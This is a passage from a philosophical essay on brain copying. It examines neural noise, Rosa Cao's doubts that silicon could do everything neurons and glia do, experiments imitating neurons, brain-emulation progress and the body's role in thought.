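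The woman's reports cannot settle the matter, because her outputs are the same whichever side is right. If she seemed to notice a change in her belief, Pelczar would say that her introspection was mistaken because it checked the disconnected part. Mainstream functionalists can likewise say that her outputs no longer reveal what she believes.

### The same dispositions, different deeds

Even a perfect copy may not do everything the person does. Pruss assumes that his black boxes are deterministic, so the same state and input always lead to the same output. Pelczar prefers to describe a brain's dispositions as probabilities, such as the probability that its outputs will be in a certain state a moment from now, given its present inputs. A copy could match all of the brain's probabilities and still act differently.

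Take a single synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. When a spike (a brief electrical pulse) arrives, the synapse may or may not release transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. Suppose that it releases transmitter for 30% of spikes, at random. (The number is invented for the example.) Two perfect copies of this synapse, A and B, start in the same state and receive the same spikes. For any one spike:

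- the chance that both release is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- the chance that neither releases is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- so the chance that they do the same thing is 0.58

Two copies of the synapse will each release transmitter about 300 times over a thousand spikes, but the chance that they do the same thing for ten spikes in a row is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Neither copy is inaccurate, because if someone could return the original synapse to its starting state and run it again, the second run would differ from the first in the same way.

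A chip that instead replayed a recording of A's releases would match everything A did the first time. But it would not have the same disposition, because it would repeat the recording exactly on every later run, while a real synapse would not.

The "chance" in this example might stand for molecular details that a description of neurons leaves out, rather than fundamental randomness. If molecules behave deterministically, two brains that matched molecule for molecule and received exactly the same input would never diverge, though two that matched only neuron by neuron still would.

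Whether this matters outside the synapse depends on how far a small difference spreads. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, in living rats. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to, and a detectable rise in the firing rate of the local network. From this they calculated that the voltage across a neuron's membrane must vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus, and that this variation is pure noise, carrying no information.

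If each of the 28 spikes had the same effect as the original one, the next step would add 784 more. But such growth cannot continue for long in a healthy brain. According to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, the low and variable firing in this area suggests that small fluctuations do not build up into bursts in which every neuron fires at once. So the extra spike can change which neurons fire, and when, while the overall level of activity stays much the same.

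London and colleagues concluded that if noise makes the exact timing of single spikes unreliable, the brain could still compute reliably by using the rate at which neurons fire. It could also use large, sudden changes in voltage, but they rarely saw any, so they favored firing rates. If they are right, a copy could differ from the original in many individual spikes and still carry the same information.

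Some parts of the cortex are less noisy than others, though. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from one layer of the same area in mice that were using their whiskers to touch things (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, 2015). More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods, measured in milliseconds, just after a touch. The number of spikes often varied as little as theoretically possible from one touch to the next. Some of what looks like noise in other recordings may therefore come from movements that the experimenters did not control, or from the state of the animal's brain. A copy of this layer would have to get the timing of its spikes right.

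A difference in one neuron can sometimes change behaviour. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating a single neuron in a rodent's motor cortex can make a whisker move, and stimulating one in the barrel cortex has a weak but statistically significant effect on the animal's behaviour. In the barrel cortex experiments, researchers made the neuron fire a rapid series of spikes, so the results do not show that one stray spike would be enough to change behaviour. But two copies of a brain differ at a great many synapses every second, and some of those differences will change the outcome of a close decision. Once the copies act differently, they see and hear different things from then on.

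### How much error a copy can afford

Noise also makes a copy easier to build in one respect, because the brain is not perfectly precise. Chalmers (1996) argues in *The Conscious Mind* that for cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Because of noise, a biological system's result on a given operation can fall anywhere within a certain range. If an artificial copy's result falls within the same range, it may differ from the original's result on that occasion, but the original could just as well have produced it.

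Besides staying within the band, the copy has to produce each result about as often as the original does. At the synapse in the example, releasing transmitter and not releasing it are both within the band for every spike, so a dead chip that never released any would pass that test every time. How closely the rates must match depends on how steady the original's rate is. If a chip released transmitter for 31% of spikes instead of 30%, an observer would need something like 8,000 spikes to be reasonably confident of the difference. If the synapse's own rate drifted by more than that one percentage point from day to day, the error would hardly matter.

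Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, does not think noise helps Chalmers. He points out that neurons' own activity changes them, so they do not respond to the same stimulus the same way twice. The rules the system follows keep changing, and the effects build up over time. Comparing single operations does not capture this. He regards the noise itself as another functional difference between living and artificial systems.

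He is right that comparing single operations is not enough. A chip that copied a neuron's responses on one day would soon be out of date, so a good copy must also change with use as the neuron would. But that doesn't mean every small error grows into a difference that matters. Two runs of the same brain would also drift apart, and a copy that drifts in the same ways and to the same extent is still a good copy. The errors to worry about are those that always push in one direction. If a chip strengthened its connections slightly too much every time the person learned something, after some years the copy might behave in ways the person never would have. Whether silicon parts could avoid such errors depends on how neurons work and what engineers can build.

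The standard for behaving the same is therefore a match in probabilities over whole stretches of behaviour. If *s* is the state in which the person and the copy both start, *i* is the series of inputs they receive, and *b* is any course of behaviour, the copy behaves as the person does if

P(*b*, given *s* and *i*) for the copy = P(*b*, given *s* and *i*) for the person.

A neuron-by-neuron copy would meet this standard if everything it left out affected behaviour only as noise, and if it had the same amount of noise of its own. Given the same inputs, surroundings and sort of body, it would be as likely as the person to do any given thing, but it would not live the same life moment by moment. If the person sings in the shower about three mornings in ten, so will the copy, but often on different mornings.

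## Whether silicon could do everything that neurons do

The neuron replacement scenario and premise 2 both assume that silicon parts could take over the work of neurons. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that this is much less likely than philosophers have supposed.

### Cao's argument

Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. To replace a neuron, a part has to do what the neuron did.
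2. What a part has to do limits what it can consist of, and the limits tighten as the list of jobs grows.
3. Neurons and the cells around them do far more than pass on electrical pulses, and much of the rest affects how the brain works.
4. So a part that did everything a neuron does might have to be much like a neuron.

Artificial hearts illustrate step 2. A heart's main job is to pump blood, and a device made of plastic and metal can do that. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* counts a total artificial heart as a duplicate of a heart, although it does not belong to the same natural kind. But a living heart also releases a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete salt and water. An artificial heart that did this too would have to make the hormone or carry a supply of it, and fewer designs could do both jobs. Cao thinks philosophers have mostly relied on examples with a single clear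 function, while evolution has given the brain's parts many functions that are hard to separate.

Cao argues as a functionalist. She does not claim that living tissue has a special power beyond what it does, and her argument is compatible with Chalmers's view that systems with the same organisation have the same mental states. She disputes premise 2 but not premise 1. In one of her examples, a functionalist has no objection to a green brain, because the brain's greyish pink colour has no function. But perhaps no collection of green materials could do everything that a brain does. A green copy would then be physically impossible, even though colour in itself makes no difference to the mind.

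Someone might object that functionalism without multiple realisability is not functionalism. Cao replies that a theory of mind should not settle in advance whether other materials can do the brain's work, because that is an empirical question. A functionalist and an identity theorist might agree about which things in the actual world have minds, and disagree only about why.

Her doubts are about copying everything a brain does in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities, tested under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties of neurons matter there. She cites artificial neural networks for vision and hearing as fairly successful examples. But she warns that even if a machine's answer can take several forms, this does not show that several materials could carry out the thinking behind it. A chess computer, for example, can show its move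 on a screen, speak it or push the piece, and players accept all of these because they can easily translate between them.

### What neurons do besides firing

In the simplest model, a neuron adds up the signals that reach it and fires a spike if the total passes a threshold. A chip with input and output wires could easily do this much.

A chip that copied only a neuron's main output would miss even some of its electrical signals. A neuron receives most of its input on branches called dendrites, which can produce small spikes of their own. Cao points out that such a spike can release transmitter nearby while rarely affecting the cell body.

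Nitric oxide is harder for a chip to handle. It is a gas whose molecules are small enough to pass through cell membranes. Most transmitters act on receptors close to where a cell releases them, but nitric oxide spreads in all directions and reaches cells that have no synapse with the one that made it. In some of the experiments Cao cites, nitric oxide changed how readily neurons responded to their input. In others, nitric oxide from blood vessels affected nerve fibres. A chip among living neurons would have to detect the gas, release it in the right amounts and let it through, since solid silicon could block gas that used to pass between neighbouring cells.

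Nitric oxide itself is the biggest problem midway through the surgery, while some neurons remain. Once every neuron is a chip, nothing in the brain needs the real gas, and the chips could send each other numbers for how much would have arrived. Chalmers's transducers are likewise no longer needed between two silicon neighbours. Computation and wiring remain a problem, because each chip has to influence many others that its neuron had no synapse with, by the right amount and after the right delay. Godfrey-Smith quotes a similar worry from Block about transmitters that seep slowly through the fluid between cells, and about gap junctions, which are direct openings between neurons that let many kinds of molecule through. Block thought that these might be "difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space", although he set the point aside for the sake of argument.

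The list of parts also includes glial cells. Those called astrocytes surround many synapses and help regulate them, partly by releasing their own signalling molecules. In 2016, researchers found that astrocytes in fruit flies directly control some behaviour, including the startle response and movement towards or away from chemicals. Cao also cites a study in which adult mice learned better, and their synapses changed more readily, after researchers had grafted human glial progenitor cells (cells that develop into glia) into their brains. Chalmers's surgeon is willing to replace glia as well as neurons. But living neurons cannot survive without glia, so while any neurons remain, the substitutes would also have to keep them alive.

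Cao uses examples of molecules with two jobs to argue that the brain's signalling is hard to separate from its upkeep. Cells use ATP as fuel, but neurons and astrocytes also release it as a signal. When cells break ATP down, they produce adenosine, which acts on receptors in neurons and mostly makes them less active, so very active tissue tends to slow itself down. A chip that runs on electricity wouldn't do this unless engineers added a mechanism for it. Engineers also couldn't simply substitute a similar molecule. Neurons respond to guanosine, a close relative of adenosine, but its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's.

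In *The hemo-neural hypothesis* (2008), Moore and Cao proposed that blood flow has a role in processing information in the brain, challenging the usual view that it only supports the brain's metabolism.

A good copy must also change with use, as neurons do. Cao suggests counting these internal changes among a neuron's outputs, because they alter how it will respond later. Someone who wanted to duplicate a brain for only a few hundred milliseconds might be able to ignore most of them, though some may matter even then, as when a sense adapts to a constant stimulus. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution may have relied on chemical synapses for this because they are easy to adjust. A brain with purely electrical connections might be very fast but would have trouble rewiring itself through experience. Engineers, however, have other ways to make a connection adjustable. A memristor, for example,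 is an electrical component whose conductivity changes with the current that has passed through it, and *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes it as a leading candidate for an artificial synapse.

Speed matters because much of behaviour depends on timing. A goalkeeper who makes the right dive two seconds late doesn't stop the ball. Silicon switches much faster than neurons fire, so a chip that only added up signals would easily keep up with a brain, but one that also had to calculate the effects of thousands of chemical reactions might be too slow.

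Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao's influence, uses timing to argue that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate is incoherent. If one process in the copy takes a millisecond longer, or two processes are slightly less synchronised, the copy differs functionally from the original. He thinks two systems can only be more or less similar in function. He is probably right that no chip would match a neuron in every detail. But premise 2 requires only a match at a stated level of detail, with the tolerance for noise that any copy of a brain needs. A difference of a millisecond will sometimes fall within that tolerance.

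He also points to brain waves, the large-scale rhythms that electrodes pick up from many cells at once. They depend partly on movements of ions too weak to set off a spike. In a 2020 experiment, Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, so that a fly's brain activity would reveal which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers used light to activate a reward circuit, so that the flies associated the smaller object with reward, the flies attended to that object more often. Its flicker also became synchronised with the brain's own faster rhythm. This links the rhythm to attention, but it leaves open whether the rhythm helps to direct attention or only accompanies spikes that do. If the rhythm does help, a copy that reproduced only the spikes would lack part of what directs attention.

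### Simulating the brain in finer detail

The obvious reply to Cao is to add the missing details to the copy. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (Parra, 2025) argues against the idea of chips that match neurons. In a comment on the essay, Mitchell Porter replies that the processes accompanying the spike only require a somewhat finer simulation. If adenosine matters, the programmer can add a variable that rises and falls as adenosine would.

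The amount of computation needed depends on how detailed the simulation has to be. Programs that simulate atoms usually advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond is a massive computation. She concludes that some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available, even if a computer could run them in theory. *Is the mind a program?* estimates that a classical computer on Earth could simulate a brain only in much less detail than the level of atoms and molecules.

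A slow simulation could still get the order and relative timing of events right. Parra objects that this does not help if the simulation takes longer than the age of the universe. A copy with a body would be useless as a copy long before that point. He compares it to a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds instead of milliseconds.

But a finer simulation does not have to go down to atoms. Engineers simulate the flow of water without tracking its molecules, and a programmer could track the concentration of nitric oxide in each small region of the brain instead of each molecule. Parra accepts that fluid simulations work, but only within the range of conditions they were designed for. The same program will not show what happens to the fluid at an extremely high temperature. According to the forum post *Is the mind a program?*, a level of detail is suitable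 only if a description of the brain at that level can be used to predict its later states at that level, without any finer information. For a noisy brain, predicting the probabilities of those states is enough.

A level above single molecules may meet this condition, because molecules in a warm, wet brain jostle at random all the time and people still think coherently. Whatever a brain does reliably therefore cannot depend on exactly where each molecule is. It might still depend on the concentrations of hundreds of substances in each of many small compartments, which would be a great deal to simulate.

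Current estimates of computing needs assume much simpler models. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of research on copying brains in computers, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) considered neurons modelled as either single points or five connected compartments. For a mouse brain, they estimated one to two terabytes of memory and about 0.1 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). The survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives the same memory but 5 to 10 petaflops, which is 50 to 100 times as much. For a human brain, it gives one to three petabytes of memory and about 10,000 petaflops. The gap between the two mouse figures shows how rough such estimates are. Adding glia, diffusing gases and metabolism would raise the estimates, and how far depends on how much of that chemistry the simulation needs.

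### How much of the detail matters

Another reply is that most of these details do not matter to thought. People lose neurons as they age and mostly remain themselves. Surgeons remove or disconnect half of the cerebral cortex in some children with severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to talk and attend school.

These cases show that a brain can do without many of its neurons, but the neurons that remain are living cells that still respond to nitric oxide and depend on glia. A silicon copy would have all of the parts, but every one of them would lack these features. The brain's ability to work with fewer neurons does not show that it could work if every neuron lacked them.

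Drugs provide a better test, because they alter one kind of molecular process throughout the brain. Caffeine blocks receptors for adenosine, a molecule involved in both energy use and signalling. After a strong coffee, people are more alert, but they still believe that Paris is the capital of France. So a copy could probably get the effects of adenosine somewhat wrong and still keep beliefs like this one. But Cao cites reports of Parkinson's patients who developed a gambling disorder while taking drugs to replace dopamine. Changing one chemical signal can therefore change what a person wants and does, even if most of their beliefs stay the same.

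When a drug disturbs one system in the brain, the others are still intact and can compensate. Neurons adjust their sensitivity when their activity stays too high or too low for a while, and glia help by releasing a protein. So the fact that people tolerate a disturbance to one system is weak evidence about a copy that lacks several.

Still, the examples suggest that how detailed a copy must be depends on what it is meant to share with the original. A person's long-standing beliefs survive sleep, coffee and most fevers, while mood, attention and the exact timing of behaviour change with each. A copy too crude to behave exactly as the person does might still preserve whatever in the brain stores such beliefs. Cao's argument is strongest against a copy that matches the person in everything. Premise 2 might not require such a close match if belief depends on less fine-grained features of the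 brain's organisation than behaviour does.

Defenders of the copy can also argue that one difference can compensate for another, as Aizawa did with voltage and resistance. Engineers might leave out nitric oxide and adjust the connections between chips to produce the same overall effect. But in Aizawa's circuit, only the current had to stay the same, and one change was enough to preserve it. Nitric oxide affects several things at once, so a substitute would have to reproduce all of those effects in all the circumstances that matter. It would then have to do nearly everything nitric oxide does, which is close to Cao's point that a function limits what can perform it.

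Chirimuuta points out that living systems keep a function going while their parts change, which suggests a more promising version of this reply. The patterns that matter may not appear in the most detailed description, just as a tornado's spiral may not appear in a description of swirling air. A copy might then need to reproduce only the larger pattern. Cao would welcome descriptions at this middle level but is less confident that there are any that other materials could satisfy. Neither philosopher can settle this by argument alone, and the experiments so far bear on it only indirectly.

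### Imitating a single neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, a large neuron with many branches. They fed the model varied patterns of input to its synapses and trained networks to predict its output. Each network consists of layers of simple units, with each layer taking its input from the one before. The researchers increased the number of layers and found that they needed seven to predict the output accurately.

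An earlier version of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* traces the complexity to NMDA receptors. Their effect on the cell depends on the voltage already present, so inputs arriving close together on a branch can strengthen each other. A network needed only a single hidden unit to reproduce a simple model neuron that adds up its inputs. To reproduce the detailed model neuron, it needed one hidden layer when the model left out NMDA receptors and seven layers when it included them.

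The answer also depends on how much of the neuron's behaviour the network has to predict. In 2003, Poirazi and Mel found that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's output. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, such earlier studies predicted only the average firing rate, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues predicted the output millisecond by millisecond. Human neurons also seem harder to predict than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, using networks with 128 units in each layer. At every network depth the researchers tried, the network predicted the human cell less accurately. They attribute this to the human cell's larger, more complex branches and the steeper effect of its NMDA receptors.

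Imitating one cortical neuron took about 600 to 900 simple artificial ones, according to the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences' *In the Spotlight*. The original research took place at the center. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons needed that many, a copy would need roughly 50 to 80 trillion artificial neurons. The true number would be lower, since most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few branches.

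The results show that the electrical work of the dendrites is more complicated than it once seemed but can still be imitated. A chip that treats a cortical neuron as a single adder will get its timing wrong, but a network of moderate size can reproduce the electrical behaviour of even a complicated cell. However, the networks were imitating another computer model, which contained only the electrical processes its designers had put into it. That model left out nitric oxide, glia, metabolism and learning, so the results don't indicate how hard those would be to copy.

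### Electronic neurons and living cells

Engineers have also built neurons as physical circuits. In 1991, Mahowald and Douglas presented a silicon circuit that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* shows the two recordings together, with the silicon neuron's voltages on a scale ten times as large. This difference would prevent anyone from connecting the circuit directly to a living cell, but it is easy to correct.

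In 2019, Kamal Abu-Hassan and his colleagues went further by building circuits that copied a neuron's separate ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross its membrane. They set each channel's properties using recordings from neurons in the hippocampus and from neurons that control breathing. When they injected a wide range of currents, the circuits' voltages changed almost identically to those of the living neurons. This does not show that either circuit could replace a neuron in a brain, where the input would come from thousands of synapses and from chemicals in the surrounding fluid.

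In 2000, Attila Szücs and his colleagues connected an analogue electronic neuron to living neurons from a small group that produces the rhythm for part of a lobster's stomach. The researchers first isolated some of these neurons from the rest of the group, and the isolated neurons lost their normal rhythm. The team then linked them to the electronic neuron in both directions, through an artificial synapse of adjustable strength. Together, the living and electronic neurons restored the rhythm.

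The lobster experiment is evidence that living neurons can work with an electronic one, as the halfway stage of the surgery requires. But the lobster circuit only has to repeat a rhythm, and the artificial connection passed only electrical current. The result fits Cao's view that engineers can copy narrow capacities. It would be stronger evidence against her view if the electronic neuron had kept adjusting to hormones and to changes in the other cells over weeks, as the original would have.

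Other devices respond to chemical signals. In 2020, Keene and colleagues connected an artificial device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine made a lasting change to the strength of the connection, much as activity changes a synapse. But the device responded to only one transmitter, and its makers used organic material instead of silicon. Cao might take this as a small example of her thesis, since the engineers turned to a material more like the brain's to make the part do more of what a synapse does.

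### Memory prostheses

In the human brain, researchers have come closest to the surgeon's operation with electronic devices for the hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories. In 2018, Robert Hampson and his colleagues tested one in patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from CA3 and CA1, two areas of the hippocampus that lie one after the other on a pathway. They used the recordings to build a mathematical model for each patient that predicted the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3.

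Then, while the patients were viewing the image, the team electrically stimulated CA1 with the patterns the model predicted. The patients' performance on the task improved by 37%, and their memory for the images in a later test improved by 35%.

The model left out nitric oxide and astrocytes, yet the firing patterns it calculated were useful to the patient's brain. That is some evidence that spikes carry much of the information CA3 sends to CA1. But the device stimulated a hippocampus that was still there, and the patient's own tissue stored the image and later retrieved it. A pacemaker similarly supplies one electrical signal a heart needs, while the heart still does the pumping. To test replacement, researchers would have to show that memory works normally when CA1 is missing and a device sends signals to the next area in its place.

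### How far researchers have got with whole brains

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. An emulation is therefore close to a silicon copy, but uses a program instead of the surgeon's chips.

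To build one, researchers need a map of how the brain's neurons connect, called a connectome, and recordings of what the neurons do. The survey gives roughly this picture of where they stand:

| Animal | Neurons | Map of connections | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete maps | About half of the nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing under way | About 80% of the brain, but slowly |
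| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for a male and a female brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Small samples in patients |

The most impressive whole-brain model is of the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues used a connectome to simulate more than 125,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total reached a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the predicted transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which would help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They then used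 light to switch neurons on or off in living flies, and the results largely matched the predictions. The model also identified neurons involved in grooming the antennae.

This is the best evidence so far that a copy could leave out much of what Cao describes. A wiring diagram with identical, simplified neurons was enough to predict which cells take part in a behaviour. But predicting which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts is much less than behaving as the fly does. The model does not learn, has no glia, and does not represent whether the fly is hungry or tired. Feeding on contact with sugar is also the sort of narrow capacity that Cao expects engineers to be able to copy.

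Work on the roundworm suggests that wiring alone may not be enough to do more than this. Researchers published the first map of its nervous system in 1986, and it has only about 300 neurons, yet according to the survey, models of it reproduce only specific behaviours. Part of the problem is missing information. A map made with an electron microscope shows which cells connect but little about which receptors and channels they have, and recordings mostly capture electrical activity. Hundreds of other signalling molecules affect how these circuits work, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still poorly understand the functional importance of gap junctions, specific proteins, glia and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond). Cao thinks that much the same details stand in the way of a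 silicon copy, and people who hope to build one have not settled whether they can leave these details out.

The survey's website sets a fairly low bar for a "minimal" emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types and run at the timescale of spikes, but it may treat each neuron as a single point. A model could therefore count as an emulation even if it ignored the dendrites, whose effects Beniaguev and colleagues needed seven network layers to reproduce. According to the survey, meeting the minimum does not make an emulation accurate.

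Forecasts for small animals are nonetheless optimistic. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reported estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, estimates that a project to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It lists a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

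These estimates come from people who want the work to happen. One of the survey's authors works for the Allen Institute, and another, Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems, which works on brain emulation. This is a reason to look closely at what a demonstration involves, though not to dismiss the estimates. If a company shows a simulated fly walking across a screen, for example, a controller that engineers built into the simulated body may produce the walking, while the brain model does little more than choose a direction. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field still has no standard way to judge an emulation. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off, as well as predictions of neural activity.

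Researchers could also use a good emulation of a fly to test Cao's argument directly. They could remove the simulated glia, or hold a neuromodulator constant, and see whether the model still behaved like a fly in new situations. If it did, a silicon fly could do without that detail. If its behaviour went wrong and they couldn't correct it by adjusting the remaining parts, they would have to put the detail back and add it to the list of things a chip must do.

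## What the body contributes to behaviour and meaning

Chalmers's surgeon leaves the patient's body in place, and Moravec's surgeon connects the finished program to a new body. But a brain emulation could also run on a computer with no body. Embodiment is the thesis that thought depends on having a body that senses and acts. If it is true, a program without a body might not behave or believe as the person did, even if it matched the brain exactly.

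People use the word for at least three different claims:

- The causal claim: the body supplies causes of thought. An empty stomach, for example, makes a person think about lunch.
- The constitutive claim: the body is part of what thinks, just as the brain is.
- The claim about meaning: concepts get their meaning from sensing and acting, so nobody could fully have the concept of a cup without ever having seen or held anything like one.

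The same fact often fits more than one of these claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, people typically gesture when they speak, and gesturing helps them process language. Someone who accepts only the causal claim will say that moving the hands helps the brain find words, while someone who accepts the constitutive claim can say that the movement is part of the thinking.

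If only the causal claim is true, a silicon copy will go wrong without bodily signals, but there is no reason to doubt a copy that has a suitable body. The constitutive claim is a bigger problem, because it implies that copying only the brain copies only part of the thinker. Engineers could copy the rest as well, unless the rest has to be alive. The claim about meaning is mainly a problem for machines that have never had a body. A copy of an adult starts with whatever decades of seeing and handling things have left in her brain, though what its thoughts are about may also depend on its own history and surroundings.

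### Copying a hungry person

Suppose engineers scan a woman's brain at noon, when she has not eaten since seven, and run the copy in three ways: (a) with no signals from inside a body, (b) with those signals frozen as they were at noon, and (c) with a simulated body. In every run, the copy sees through a camera, hears through a microphone, and speaks through a loudspeaker. The table shows what some of the missing signals would have done.

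| Signal | In the woman | (a) No signals | (b) Frozen at noon | (c) Simulated body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones | Ghrelin, from the stomach, is high before lunch and falls after it. Leptin, from fat cells, reflects how much fat she has stored. | Both are at zero. | Ghrelin stays high whatever the copy does. | Both change as hers would. |
| Gut | Nerves fire more as food stretches her stomach. | The nerves are silent. | The nerves fire as they do for an empty stomach. | The nerves fire more when the copy eats simulated food. |
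| Heart | Pressure sensors in her arteries fire in time with each beat. | The sensors are silent. | The sensors are stuck at one point in a single beat. | The sensors follow a simulated pulse. |

The absence of a bodily signal can itself affect the brain, so the copy in (a) would probably feel hungry. People born unable to make leptin are ravenous from infancy because their brains respond as if they had no fat left. Similarly, if the pressure sensors were silent, the brain would react as if blood pressure had collapsed and signal the heart to beat harder, but nothing in the copy would respond. The copy could probably still name the capital of France, but if someone asked how it felt, its answer would differ from the woman's almost at once. Within hours or days, hunger and distress might take over the rest of its conversation.

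The copy in (b) would start out much more like her. At noon both would say that they wanted lunch. By two o'clock she would have eaten and gone back to work, while the copy would still be talking about food. The sight of a meal might relieve its hunger briefly. In 2015, Yiming Chen and colleagues found that neurons that promote hunger in mice quieten within seconds of the animal finding food, before it has eaten any. But the copy's ghrelin would not then fall. After a fright, the woman's adrenal glands would release cortisol, which acts on her brain and helps to end the stress response. The copy's cortisol would stay at its noon level, so its brain would lack the usual signal to stop. The copy would also miss the fall in cortisol that most people have towards evening.

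The copy in (c) could behave as the woman would. It would get hungry, eat, and lose interest in food. If the simulated stomach emptied too slowly, the copy would eat a little less each day than she does. But some errors of this kind would correct themselves, because leptin would fall as the simulated fat stores shrank, and the copy's appetite would grow.

All three runs start the same brain program in the same state. If premise 1 is true of brains, the three copies therefore share the woman's beliefs at noon, and their beliefs diverge afterwards as the different signals take effect. Supporters of the constitutive claim can reject this, because they hold that the copy in (a) has lacked part of what the woman thinks with from the start.

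### Whether a brain in a vat would need a body

The best-known defence of the constitutive claim is Cosmelli and Thompson's *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010). They start from the thought experiment in which scientists keep a brain alive in a vat while a supercomputer feeds it signals, and ask what the vat would have to do. Their subject is consciousness, but most of their biology applies to everything a brain does.

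The vat has to supply blood, or something like it. The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and its needs shift from moment to moment. When neurons in one area become more active, they and the astrocytes around them release substances that widen nearby blood vessels. Active neurons also take up more glucose through astrocytes, and the brain can raise glucose levels throughout the bloodstream by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenalin. So the vat would have to respond to regulation by the brain, and a technician could not simply set the supply from outside.

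The supercomputer has a similar problem, because what reaches the eye depends on where the brain has just pointed it. Every fibre of the optic nerve would need a signal that matched the brain's latest eye movement. Muscles add to the problem. Cosmelli and Thompson cite models of feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which the state of the muscles depends on what they have recently done, and the nerves only partly control them. They conclude that a working vat would have to be a substitute body, with its own internal regulation, senses and movements.

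They also conclude from this that the brain and body together probably realise consciousness. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa call this kind of step the coupling-constitution fallacy, because one process can depend closely on another without being part of it. For example, a muscle contracts when a nerve releases transmitter, but the release is not part of the contraction. Adams and Aizawa were mostly discussing notebooks and other tools that some philosophers count as parts of their users' minds, but their point also applies to the body. It fits what *The essential embodiment thesis* (Maiese, 2011) describes as the prevailing view, that brain activity depends on the body only as an instrument.

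Cosmelli and Thompson expected this reply, because Block had already made a similar one. They answer that nobody has a criterion for telling causes from constituents in this case. Ideally, researchers would change the neurons, hold everything else constant and see what happened to the mind. But any change in neural activity also changes blood flow, hormones and so on, so they could never isolate the brain's contribution.

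This shows that the line between thinking and other processes is hard to find, but not that the body's processes count as thinking. Changing how hard the heart pumps always affects the kidneys, but the kidneys do not pump blood. Adams and Aizawa are right that dependence on the body is not enough to make the body part of thinking. They still need to explain what makes a process thinking, as does everyone else in the dispute. A functionalist might answer separately for each belief. It is hard to see what part the stomach plays in the belief that whales are mammals. It more plausibly plays a part in the belief that one is hungry, though even there it may only be the cause.

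A silicon copy would not need much of what the vat must provide to a living brain, such as oxygen and glucose. It would still need the body's signals, including those carried by molecules, such as cortisol, that also help to keep neurons supplied. A simulated body could provide these signals.

Stapleton, in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, argues that artificial systems can think as humans do only if they are "internally embodied", with something like a physiology and not just limbs and sensors. The simulated body in (c) is an attempt to meet this condition, which an ordinary robot would not meet. *Functional body and sentient body* goes further and argues that the mind depends on a body that feels as well as moves. That would rule out the copy only if nothing made of silicon could feel.

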